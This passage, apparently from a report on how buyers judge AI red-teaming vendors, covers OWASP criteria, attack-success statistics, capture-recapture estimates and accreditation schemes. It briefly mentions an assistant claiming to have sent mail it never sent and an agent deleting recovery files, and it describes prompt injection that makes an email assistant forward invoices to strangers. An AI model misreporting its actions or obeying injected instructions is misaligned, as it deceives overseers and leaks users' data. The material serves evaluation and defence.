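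Both theories probably describe part of the market for AI assessments. A seller who passes off a scan as a tester's work knows more than the buyer, as in Akerlof's model. An honest assessor who finds nothing may know little more than the client about which flaws remain.

Good sellers in such markets need a signal, something that buyers can see and bad sellers can't easily copy. Akerlof's examples are guarantees, brand names and licences. Grigg takes a condition from the economist Michael Spence, who studied why employers value degrees. A signal separates good candidates from bad ones only if it is easier for the good ones to get. Any vendor can claim that it simulates realistic attackers, but producing a client's marked invoice from the tester's own mailbox is fairly easy for a tester who can carry out the attack and very hard for one who can't.

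### OWASP's criteria for choosing a vendor

On February 4, 2026, OWASP published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, version 1.0. The guide is for companies choosing a consultancy or an automated tool, and one of its aims is to help them recognise offers that consist only of jailbreaks.

OWASP's guide divides AI products into simple and advanced systems, according to a summary by Help Net Security. Simple systems include customer chatbots, internal assistants that answer staff questions, and tools that search company documents. A vendor should be able to attack these by holding long conversations, inventing personas and manipulating the document search. It should also repeat its attempts, since a model may refuse in one session and comply in another.

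Advanced systems can take actions. They include agents with tools, products built on the Model Context Protocol, and groups of agents that pass messages to each other. The email assistant is an advanced system because it can send mail. For these systems, OWASP expects vendors to test whether an attacker can tamper with the format of tool calls, spread bad instructions from one agent to another, or get an ordinary user's agent to run an administrator's tool. Vendors also have to test across sessions, because an instruction planted in an agent's memory may not take effect until a later session.

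The guide also has a quick screening list for executives. These are the main signs, including OWASP's warning about unexplained scores:

| Signs of a strong vendor | Signs of a weak vendor |
|---|---|
| Reproducible tests over several turns of conversation | Stock jailbreaks passed off as original work |
| Custom tests that produce new findings | Promises of one-click testing or complete coverage |
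| Reports that connect technical failures to business harm | Tests of the model's text but not of its tool calls or actions |
| People verify the most serious findings | Severity scores that the vendor doesn't explain |

Some of these signs are more informative than others under Spence's condition. A vendor can easily fake the connection to business harm by adding a paragraph about reputational damage to the write-up of each jailbreak. Faking a new finding in the client's own product is harder, provided the client checks it.

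OWASP wants vendors to report measurements that buyers can interpret. For simple systems, these include the jailbreak success rate, how often attacks get past the guardrails, how often the system makes things up, and how serious any leaks are. For agents, they include the rate of unsafe tool calls and how often one agent contaminates another. A buyer can learn more from these figures than from a single score out of 100, but each figure still depends on how the vendor measured it.

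Reproducibility is a central requirement in the guide. OWASP asks for logs detailed enough to replay a multi-step attack exactly. It also asks for tests that developers can rerun automatically whenever they change the product, and for a sandbox, an isolated copy of the product where testers can let an agent delete files or send messages without doing damage.

The criteria on data handling address a risk that buyers can easily overlook. A successful test of the email assistant leaves the assessor with real invoices, and if an outside company's model judges the responses, that company may receive the invoices too. OWASP tells buyers to ask how long the vendor keeps prompts and outputs, who can see them, how it separates them from other clients' data, and whether model providers receive any. For sensitive products, it recommends considering tools that buyers can run on their own servers. XBOW,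 in its advice on choosing a vendor, also suggests asking whether the vendor trains its AI on customers' data.

OWASP names no authors on its web page for the guide, so buyers can't tell from that page whether vendors helped write it. Vendors do support the wider project. In a March press release that also promoted the guide, OWASP (2026) welcomed F5, NeuralTrust, Fujitsu and other companies as new sponsors, and some of them said they had contributed to other OWASP guidance. In the newsletter announcing the criteria, OWASP (2026) also invited submissions to a "vendor-neutral" catalogue of red-teaming products.

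None of this shows that a vendor influenced the criteria. But many of the project's sponsors sell AI security tools, so the project may attract volunteers who think of AI security as a separate speciality with its own products. The German testing firm usd criticises the guide for, among other things, being too narrow in this way.

### Three objections from usd

usd calls the guide solid guidance and then makes three criticisms. The first is that dividing products into simple and advanced ones is too crude. A "simple" chatbot may handle sensitive data, connect to internal systems or trigger actions, so its label says little about the risk. The document assistant with an open payroll folder is an example. OWASP would class it as simple, but an employee could use it to look up a colleague's salary.

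usd also objects that the guide gives automated tools too much prominence. Tools do useful standard checks, but in usd's view they can't yet match the creative, context-specific work of an experienced tester. This is only partly convincing. OWASP expects people to verify serious findings, and AI agents can now find and exploit real flaws, though testers still report that these tools struggle with rules specific to one business.

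The third objection is that the guide covers only AI red teaming, while AI products sit inside websites, mobile apps and other software that attackers can also use. This objection has the best outside support. The flaws Alt Security found were in the software that connects AI assistants to other systems, and Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems without attacking the model. In its separate guidance on AI security testing, OWASP recommends combining AI red teaming with conventional application testing, so a buyer who reads both documents will get the advice usd finds missing.

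The second and third objections are also reasons to hire usd, whose human testers cover the whole system. The first is less self-serving, because any assessor could study a product's actual risks instead of relying on its category.

### Where other checklists agree and differ

RockCyber's *AI Red Team Evaluation Methods* (2026) reduces the choice to four questions. Did the assessor test the whole system or only the model? Can someone reproduce every finding from its record? Did the parties decide before testing which results would block a release? Does each blocking finding show that the product is unfit for its purpose, or only that it can be embarrassing?

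The third question is RockCyber's most useful addition. A company that sets its threshold after seeing the findings will be tempted to choose one that lets the product ship on time. The email assistant's operator could write down in advance that any way for an outsider to get a document will stop the launch, while rude language will be listed as an issue to address later.

RockCyber is a security consultancy. Its writer is a credited author of OWASP guidance, according to RockCyber's *Publications & standards*, so its agreement with OWASP is not independent confirmation. Its emphasis on a written scope and a release rule also suits a firm that advises clients, although an operator can write both without hiring anyone.

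Gray Swan's *7 Deadly Signs of AI Security Snake Oil* (2026) warns mainly against vendors who show little interest in the client's product. In its view, vendors should first ask what the agent can do and what data it can see, instead of starting with lists of known threats such as OWASP's top ten. Gray Swan also distrusts vendors who generate attacks with the same model they are protecting, because the attacker and the target may share blind spots.

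Another of its signs concerns harm without an attacker, such as when an employee tells an agent to delete "old files" and the agent deletes every recovery file. An assessment limited to security could leave out such accidents, so a buyer who cares about them needs to put them in the scope.

Promptfoo's nine questions are much narrower. Promptfoo wrote them for readers of research papers who want to know what an attack success rate means:

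1. Is the rate per attempt, per prompt or per category of goal?
2. How many tries did the attacker get?
3. Did the attack stop at the first success?
4. What settings controlled the model's output, such as its randomness and maximum length?
5. Are the prompts public, and who decided that they were harmful?
6. Which policy defines a violation, and which version of it?
7. What was the judge, and how often is it wrong?
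8. How did the testers combine the categories?
9. What is the rate without any attack?

Most of these choices can move a rate by many percentage points, as the experiments on attempt budgets and judges showed. The eighth question matters when the categories differ in size. Suppose an assessor achieves 9 of 90 goals for offensive text and 5 of 10 goals for data theft. Pooling the goals gives a success rate of 14%, but averaging the two categories' rates gives 30%. A buyer worried about data theft would want the 50% rate for that category.

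A vendor could answer all nine questions perfectly about a test that didn't cover the client's mailbox. A buyer who asked RockCyber's questions would discover that omission, but wouldn't learn from them that the judge was wrong half the time. The two lists therefore work well together. Promptfoo also suggests reporting the typical number of attempts and the cost per success, which would help a buyer estimate how much effort an attacker needs.

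OWASP, RockCyber and Gray Swan want assessors to test the client's system, not just the model. OWASP, RockCyber and XBOW want findings that someone else can reproduce. XBOW also advises buyers to ask for a sample report from a real customer before they sign. Such a report is a good signal in Spence's sense, because a firm that has only run scanners will have trouble supplying a convincing one.

Practitioners disagree most sharply about conventional security. Gray Swan considers it a warning sign when a vendor describes AI security as simple cybersecurity, because AI systems give varying outputs and many traditional rules become secondary. RockCyber follows the US cybersecurity agency CISA in treating AI red teaming as a branch of software testing, a field more than four decades old. On this view, a finding is an ordinary defect that should be given a severity, fixed and retested. Gray Swan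 is right that random outputs change how testers must count successes. But a buyer who avoided everyone with a conventional background would lose the testers most likely to notice that a mail server accepts outside addresses.

Gray Swan also tells companies that rent a model not to worry about supply-chain attacks, on the grounds that they never touch the model's training. This advice is too sweeping for agents, because these companies may still install add-ons from a public registry, and a malicious add-on is a supply-chain attack.

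Several items on these lists closely match what their publishers sell. Gray Swan's "antidotes" for three of its seven signs are a public hacking arena with over 15,000 participants, its defences for running systems, and its attack agent Shade. XBOW warns against tools that use a single agent and older products with AI "tacked on", and both warnings steer buyers towards a company like XBOW. Buyers can instead compare tools by their confirmed findings, regardless of how many agents produced them. Promptfoo recommends its own judges and attack methods alongside its questions, but the questions apply to any tool, including its own.

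RockCyber, Gray Swan, Promptfoo and XBOW cite no study showing that buyers who followed their advice got better assessments, and OWASP cites none in the announcement of its guide. All five base their advice on experience and plausible reasoning. Formal evaluation doesn't necessarily help buyers. Anderson and Moore warn in a review of security economics that a buyer would do better to pick a product at random than to trust the approvals of certain poorly run schemes.

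Vendors can also easily game a checklist once they know what is on it. A firm can quickly add "multi-turn", "stateful" and "human-verified" to its brochure, so buyers who want better evidence have to test the assessor's work.

### Replaying a finding

The easiest check is to have the client's own engineer repeat an attack from the report. RockCyber lists the minimum the assessor must record: the exact input, the version and settings of the system, the full output, the access the tester had, and the type of harm. For the invoice attack, this means the stranger's email, the employee's request and a list of the filters that were on.

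The engineer has to replay the attack more than once. Suppose an attack works 30% of the time. Five replays will all fail about 17% of the time (0.7^5), and the client might then dismiss a real flaw. With nine replays, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 4%. If the assessor has reported a success rate, the engineer can work out how many replays to run.

The engineer should also check what the assistant did, not just what it wrote. An assistant may write that it has forwarded an invoice when it hasn't sent anything. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out that Microsoft's tool PyRIT doesn't automatically verify whether an agent called a firewall's interface or changed a permission. Testers need records from the software around the model, such as the mail server's log, to confirm what the agent did.

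RockCyber advises keeping a release blocked until someone has repeated the recorded attack against the repaired product. The client should get permission to repeat the attack in advance. RockCyber cites research on AI companies that suspended good-faith testers' accounts without warning, and a suspension mid-project could make the repeat test impossible.

A buyer can catch false findings by replaying them, but needs a test with known answers or a second opinion to find what the assessor missed.

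### Planting known flaws

A buyer can plant some flaws in a copy of the product before the assessor arrives. For the email assistant, the operator's engineers might give the wrong people access to one folder, let the assistant use a colleague's calendar, and turn off the filter for text inside attachments. They keep a private list of the flaws, and they use invented data so that nobody is harmed if a flaw gets into the real product.

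Suppose a buyer plants 10 flaws in a product, and the assessor finds 7 of them plus 12 flaws that were already there. If the assessor is equally good at finding both kinds, they found about 70% of the original flaws too. The product therefore had about 17 original flaws (12 / 0.7), and about 5 of those are still undiscovered.

This estimate is very rough, because finding seven of ten planted flaws is compatible with a true detection rate from about 40% to 90%, which puts the number of real flaws between about 13 and 30. Planting more flaws would narrow the range but take more work.

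The larger problem is making the planted flaws realistic. Engineers tend to plant flaws they can think of, and an assessor is likely to think of the same ones. If the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones, the assessor will look more capable than they are. But if an assessor misses eight of ten easy flaws, the buyer can still conclude that the assessment was poor.

A buyer can test just the assessor's scoring software by slipping 20 responses known to be harmful into the thousands it will score. If the software flags only four, the buyer has good reason to distrust a low attack success rate.

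### Hiring two assessors

Anderson gives a reason to expect a second assessor to find something new: "different testers find different bugs." In Anderson's example, a product has a million flaws, and a well-funded defender has found 100,000 of them. If an attacker with very little time finds one flaw at random, there is only a 10% chance that the defender already knows about it.

Buyers can use the overlap between two reports to estimate how much both assessors missed. The method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch and check how many are marked.

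Suppose assessor A finds 12 flaws in the email assistant and assessor B finds 10, of which 6 are the same. B found 6 of A's 12 flaws, or half of them. If B finds half of all the flaws in the product, B's 10 findings imply a total of 20. In general:

estimated total = (A's findings × B's findings) ÷ shared findings = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

| | B found | B missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found | 6 | 6 | 12 |
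| A missed | 4 | 4 (estimated) | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Together the assessors found 16 different flaws, so both missed about 4 of the 20. A buyer with only A's report would have known of 12.

With such small numbers, one more or one fewer shared finding can change the estimate a good deal. Seven shared findings would give an estimate of about 17, and five would give 24. The buyer also has to confirm the findings and decide which ones match. A's "the assistant follows instructions in emails" and B's "invoices can leave the company" may describe one flaw or two.

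The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find a flaw that A found than one that A missed. This assumption fails badly if both assessors use the same tool, because they will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares AI testers to people testing a bank's security: a tester who brings lockpicks can check the doors but will have trouble fooling the staff.

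Suppose the assistant has 30 flaws, and a popular scanner can detect eight of them. A and B both run the scanner and report those eight. A then finds four more by hand, and B finds two others. They again have 12 and 10 findings, but now share eight, so the formula gives 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. They have found 14 different flaws between them, so the buyer concludes that only one is missing, when in fact 16 are.

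Without the scanner's findings, firm A has four and firm B has two, with none in common. Those numbers are too small for an estimate, but they give no reason to think that the assessors found nearly everything. A buyer should therefore ask both firms which tools they used and which findings came from those tools.

Using different tools doesn't completely remove the bias, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Two assessors will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which makes the estimate too low. If they divide the work, the estimate will be too high. For example, if A tests only the login page and B tests only the mailbox, they will share no findings and the formula won't give a usable estimate. Both assessors need the same scope and the same version of the product.

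Hiring a second assessor for a whole product roughly doubles the cost, which few buyers will accept. A cheaper option is to have two firms each spend two days on the same small component, such as the tool that sends mail, and give the rest of the work to the firm with the better confirmed findings.

### Two reports on the email assistant

Suppose an operator orders two assessments of the same email assistant. Both reports are invented, and both assessors are honest.

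| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Not stated | A stranger who can email staff but can't see the system |
| Test | 1,200 stock prompts in the chat window | Ten days by hand and with tools, on a named version with all filters on |
| Main result | 84 jailbreaks (7%), "93 out of 100, low risk" | Hidden text in an email made the assistant send invoices to an outside address in 6 of 20 runs |
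| Evidence | Screenshots of the 20 worst responses | The email, the steps, the mail-server log and a marked invoice in the tester's mailbox |
| Other results | None | 40 failed attempts to change a supplier's bank details |
| Stated gaps | None | Attachments, the mobile app and long-term memory |

The operator can conclude from Report A that the model gave some responses that an automatic judge considered harmful. Even the figure of 84 is doubtful, because a judge that wrongly flags 5% of failed attacks would produce about 60 false jailbreaks in a test of this size. The operator can't tell whether an outsider could reach the invoices, because nobody sent the assistant a malicious email. If the assessor hands over the prompts, the operator can make modest use of them by rerunning them after each update and watching for sudden changes.

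The operator can conclude from Report B that a stranger can steal invoices. The attack succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of about 15% to 52% for the true rate. If that rate is close to 30% and the attempts are independent, someone who sends five of these emails has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. An engineer can confirm the attack in an afternoon, block outside addresses at the mail server, and repeat the attack to check that the block works.

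The 40 failed attempts on the bank details are weaker evidence. They are compatible with a success rate of up to about 7% for the attacks the assessor tried, and they provide little evidence about other attacks. The operator knows nothing about attachments, but knows to test them next. Fixing the invoice flaw wouldn't make the assistant safe, and Report B gives no grounds for claiming it would.

Both reports assess the same assistant, but a customer who saw only the headlines would probably choose the assistant described as scoring 93 out of 100 over the one described as sending invoices to strangers.

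## Standards, accreditation and outside checks on assessors

A customer who can't tell a thorough report from a superficial one could rely on an outside body to vet the work. Several organisations now offer this for AI security or are preparing to. Their schemes differ in whether they check the AI product, the way assessors test it, or the testing firm.

A product standard lists what an AI product must have or do. For the email assistant, it might require that the assistant can't read mail its user has no right to see. A test standard sets out how to run a test, for example by requiring that malicious messages arrive through the inbox and that testers repeat every attack 20 times. Accreditation is an outside body's judgment that a firm is competent to do a certain kind of work.

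An operator's brochure can easily blur the difference between having its assistant tested by an accredited firm and having it pass. The firm may have found a dozen flaws that the operator never fixed. Salivio (2026), in *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade*, likewise warns that accrediting a tester doesn't make the systems it tests secure.

### AIUC-1 and insurance

AIUC-1 is a product standard for AI agents. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025, with more than 50 controls in areas from security and reliability to effects on society. Companies that want the certificate must work with an AIUC-accredited auditor. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a company that already manages its AI carefully may get certified in five to ten weeks.

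Some of the controls concern records and policies, such as logging what an agent does and telling users that they are dealing with an AI. Certification also involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks per system, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits, which is useful because agents change often. As with scanners, the number of attacks doesn't show how many are really different from each other or how often the judge is wrong.

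AIUC-1 is unusual because it is linked to insurance. AIUC's Kvist told Fortune (2025) that agents that pass the audit could get better insurance terms, much as cars with airbags do. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to obtain a policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy.

Insurance could give a certifier a reason to be strict that ordinary assessors lack. Suppose an insurer covers an agent for $1 million, and a careless audit misses a flaw that raises the chance of a full claim from 1% to 4%. The insurer's expected loss rises from $10,000 to $40,000. An ordinary assessor who misses the same flaw may lose a client, but usually doesn't pay for the damage.

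This incentive works only if the organisation that sets the standard also pays for the losses. If another insurer pays the claims and AIUC earns a fee for each policy, AIUC may gain more from certifying many products than from failing some. The incentive also applies only to the harms that the policy covers. An insurer that pays for a voice agent's mistakes but not for stolen documents has little reason to care how well anyone tested for theft. If serious incidents are rare, the insurer may take years to notice that its audits are too easy.

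Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* raises a question about governance, because AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and has a separate business that sells insurance based on the standard. Different bodies usually do these jobs, so that a mistake or conflict of interest at one doesn't affect all three. Companies including Microsoft and Cisco, which both sell guardrails, gave technical advice on the standard.

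The auditors come largely from accounting and compliance. Sensiba, which received provisional accreditation, lists the others as Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. Such firms have long experience of checking controls and records, but finding a new way to make an agent send out invoices is a different skill. The simulated attacks don't show whether an auditor has this skill, because they measure how well the product resists attack, not how many flaws the testers missed.

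### CREST's two AI accreditations

CREST, a not-for-profit body founded in 2006, accredits cybersecurity firms. In the summer of 2026 it opened two AI schemes that buyers could easily confuse.

The July scheme, AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, covers how a firm uses AI in its own work. Simpson (2026), who announced it for CREST, cites a survey in which 69% of penetration-testing providers already used AI and 85% expected clients to demand more openness about its use. The August scheme, Security Testing of AI, covers a firm's ability to test other people's AI systems. A firm with only the July accreditation may be very good at attacking websites with AI agents but have never tested an AI assistant.

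The lists of accredited firms are still short. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names ten firms in the first group accredited for using AI in penetration tests. Salivio reported in November that the first group accredited for testing AI had only four firms: Capture The Bug from New Zealand, Cyberis Reply and CyberLab from the UK, and Swarmnetics from Singapore. None of the four is among the ten, so a buyer who wants the email assistant tested and looks only for a CREST accreditation in AI could pick from the wrong list.

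Under its Security Testing of AI standard, CREST examines a firm's technical expertise, staff competence, methods, tools, quality controls, and the evidence for its conclusions. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) explains that the standard covers the whole system, including the application, document search, memory, tools, and any other software that the AI's output affects. A firm that ran a list of jailbreaks and called it an audit would not meet this standard.

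Applicants must also hold CREST's ordinary penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. This partly addresses the complaint that AI specialists neglect conventional software. The requirement may also keep out small teams that are excellent at attacking models but do no other testing.

These requirements address detection skill mostly through evidence the firm supplies about itself. The published list doesn't include a trial in which the firm has to find flaws CREST already knows about. A buyer would learn much more from such a trial than from a well-written description of methods.

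CREST wrote the standard through an industry working group, and its members include firms that will apply for accreditation. These firms have an interest in requirements they can meet, although careful members also lose if careless ones devalue the accreditation. CREST can act against firms that break its rules, whereas an ordinary vendor's promise has no comparable enforcement behind it. Compare the Cloud's *CREST introduces first independent AI standards for accredited cybersecurity providers* (2026) describes the formal compliance and disciplinary processes behind the July requirements.

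### The UK roadmap and ISO/IEC 42001

The British government has been more cautious about accrediting firms. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers the whole market for AI assurance, which includes checks for bias and legal compliance as well as security. It counts 524 companies in that market and says the quality of what they sell is unclear. Certificates in AI assurance already exist, but DSIT found their quality hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

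DSIT considered certifying assessors' processes and accrediting their firms, but decided the market wasn't mature enough for either to work well. It chose to start with professional standards for individuals. Assurance firms tailor their services to each client, so it is hard to write one set of requirements for all of them. Best practice is still changing, and a certificate might suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for IT product security, certification takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have stayed out because of the cost.

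CREST launched its accreditation less than a year later, but the two decisions don't necessarily conflict. Testing the security of systems built on language models is a much narrower job than AI assurance, and CREST could build on an existing standard for penetration tests. DSIT's warning still applies to the details. If CREST's rules had specified an attempt budget or a judge, the rules might soon have been out of date.

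In June 2026, a consortium with DSIT's support began work on the roadmap. techUK, a trade association that leads the industry group, lists the consortium's first-year tasks in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026): writing a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and mapping what information assessors need from their clients. techUK's *One year on* describes all of these as still under way. So far, the roadmap gives buyers no quality mark to look for in an assessor.

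UKAS says it is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. These are the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which a company manages its AI. UKAS checks the certifier and the certifier checks how the company is run, but neither has to attack the product. A certifier might confirm that the operator of a document assistant has a procedure for reviewing permissions, even though an employee's mistake since the last review has left the payroll folder open to everyone.

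| Scheme | What it checks | Who seeks it | Test of skill at finding flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | The company that builds or runs the agent | Attacks test the agent, not the auditor |
| CREST, AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | How a testing firm uses AI | The testing firm | Not its purpose |
| CREST, Security Testing of AI | Whether a firm can test AI systems | The testing firm | Evidence of competence, but no trial with known flaws among the published criteria |
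| UK roadmap | Nothing yet; work on ethics and skills is under way | Nobody yet | None yet |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI | The company | Not its purpose |

In every scheme that is already running, the party under examination applies for the badge itself.

### Audits of the largest developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, calling for outside auditors to see confidential information from the companies that build the most capable models, check their claims about safety and security, and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Many of the paper's several dozen authors have a stake in the idea. Two work for AIUC, and others work for organisations that already evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research.

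Their account of present practice resembles the complaints about commercial assessments. Most outside assessors rely on public information and publicly available products, so they often can't tell under what conditions a developer ran its own tests or whether it withheld bad results. Developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor may publish. Two assessments of similar models can therefore differ greatly in depth without readers being able to tell.

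Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show these differences. The levels describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation.

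AAL-1 matches current best practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier developers. AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements, and the paper sets it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

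The same idea would help someone reading an assessment of the email assistant. One assessor might accept the operator's word that the mail server blocks outside addresses. A more thorough assessor would try to send a message to an outside address. A third, to exclude deception, would also make sure that the operator hadn't switched the block on just for the test. All three could report that the server blocks outside addresses, so a reader needs to know what each assessor based that claim on.

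Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. A finding about the email assistant might lapse when the operator replaces the model or gives the assistant a new tool. A customer who received a year-old report would then know that parts of it no longer applied.

The White House has moved faster than any such system of levels. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met with the administration's AI task force in December 2026, and that each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. By the same date, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors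 to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies then have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The accord behind these dates is non-binding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The timetable Stan sets out specifies only "an external auditor", with no qualifications, required access or rules on independence. A company could therefore hire an accounting firm, a penetration-testing firm or a non-profit research group, which would each do very different work.

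The deadlines also fall in an awkward order, because the companies have to choose their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place. The companies write those standards themselves, so an auditor could report that a company fully meets its standards even if it had set them low. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting auditors define their own criteria instead of just confirming that a company meets the ones it has picked.

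### Whether accreditation would fix the market

Accreditation is meant to help buyers who cannot judge the quality of an assessment themselves. An expert body can examine an assessor once, and all the assessor's clients can use the result. If an examination costs £20,000 and the assessor has 50 clients, that is £400 per client, far less than each would pay for a second assessment. Trusted accreditation would also let careful firms charge more than firms that only run scanners, so the careful firms would have less reason to cut corners. A firm that did a bad job would risk losing its accreditation and, with it, all its future work, not just one client.

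Nick Benson, CREST's chief executive, makes a version of this argument when he distinguishes offering AI security tests from being able to carry them out well. The argument is sound if the examination can separate good assessors from bad ones. Critics object that accreditation mostly certifies a firm's procedures, and that a weak firm can still document good ones.

How much accreditation helps a buyer depends on how the accreditor examines firms. As a hypothetical example, suppose half the firms that apply are competent, and an accreditor that reviews only documents passes 95% of the competent firms and 90% of the weak ones. A buyer who picks an accredited firm then has a 51% chance of getting a competent one, compared with 50% when picking an applicant at random.

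Now suppose the accreditor gives each applicant a copy of an email assistant with ten planted flaws and passes those who find at least seven. A competent firm has an 80% chance of finding each flaw, and a weak one has a 40% chance. If the finds are independent, about 88% of competent firms and 5% of weak ones will pass. A buyer who picks an accredited firm now has a 94% chance of getting a competent one.

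A practical trial has its own problems. A large firm can send its two best testers to the trial and its newest recruits to the client, though a document review can't prevent this either. Applicants may learn what the flaws are from earlier candidates, so the accreditor has to keep writing new ones. It also has to update the product, since skill at attacking a simple chatbot doesn't show that a firm can attack an agent. This extra work makes a trial more expensive.

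Critics also object that companies can buy accreditation, at least indirectly, because they choose and pay their own auditors, as vendors did under the European scheme that Anderson criticised. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to clients, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

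They add that somebody has to check the auditors, and their model is the board that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act created to inspect the auditors of listed companies. An AI equivalent would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need the government's final approval. Without such inspections, an accreditor learns about bad work mainly from complaints, and a client who received a reassuring report has little reason to complain.

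### The allegations against Delve

Ordinary security compliance already has a large market for certificates of this kind. A SOC 2 report is an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data, and many companies ask for one before they buy software. AIUC presents SOC 2 as a model to follow, and Fortune reports that Kvist likens AIUC-1 to it. But RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) claims that the SOC 2 market is repeating the mistakes that destroyed Enron's auditor. This is weak evidence by itself, because it is a press release from a compliance consultancy with its own services to promote.

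Delve, a start-up once valued at about $300 million, marketed AI-powered software for obtaining SOC 2 and other compliance certifications quickly. An anonymous Substack post accused it of producing identical audit reports, fabricating evidence of security controls and passing certification work to unaccredited firms overseas, according to an Inc. newsletter. If the accusations are true, some of Delve's clients may have unwittingly given their own customers fraudulent documents.

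Delve denies the accusations. *The Delve Scandal*, a critical account by bsykes, summarises the reply Delve published on March 20, 2026. Delve described itself as an automation platform and said that independent auditors issue the reports. It also said that the templates were standard in the industry and that the evidence it filled in beforehand was only a starting point for clients.

The start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, later asked the company to leave its programme. Hills reports that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, cited a breakdown of trust, though that doesn't prove that anyone fabricated evidence. Hills describes the allegations as serious but still contested.

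The case therefore can't establish that certificates are for sale. One of the accusations, that unaccredited firms did the work, could even support accreditation. If it is true, a customer who had checked the auditor's name against a public register might have noticed. But a register would not have helped against an accredited auditor who approved evidence without looking at it.

If honest auditors use the same templates for many clients, as Delve says in its defence, their reports will look alike, and so will the reports of an auditor who did no work. A customer can't tell from reading a report whether the auditor did the work.
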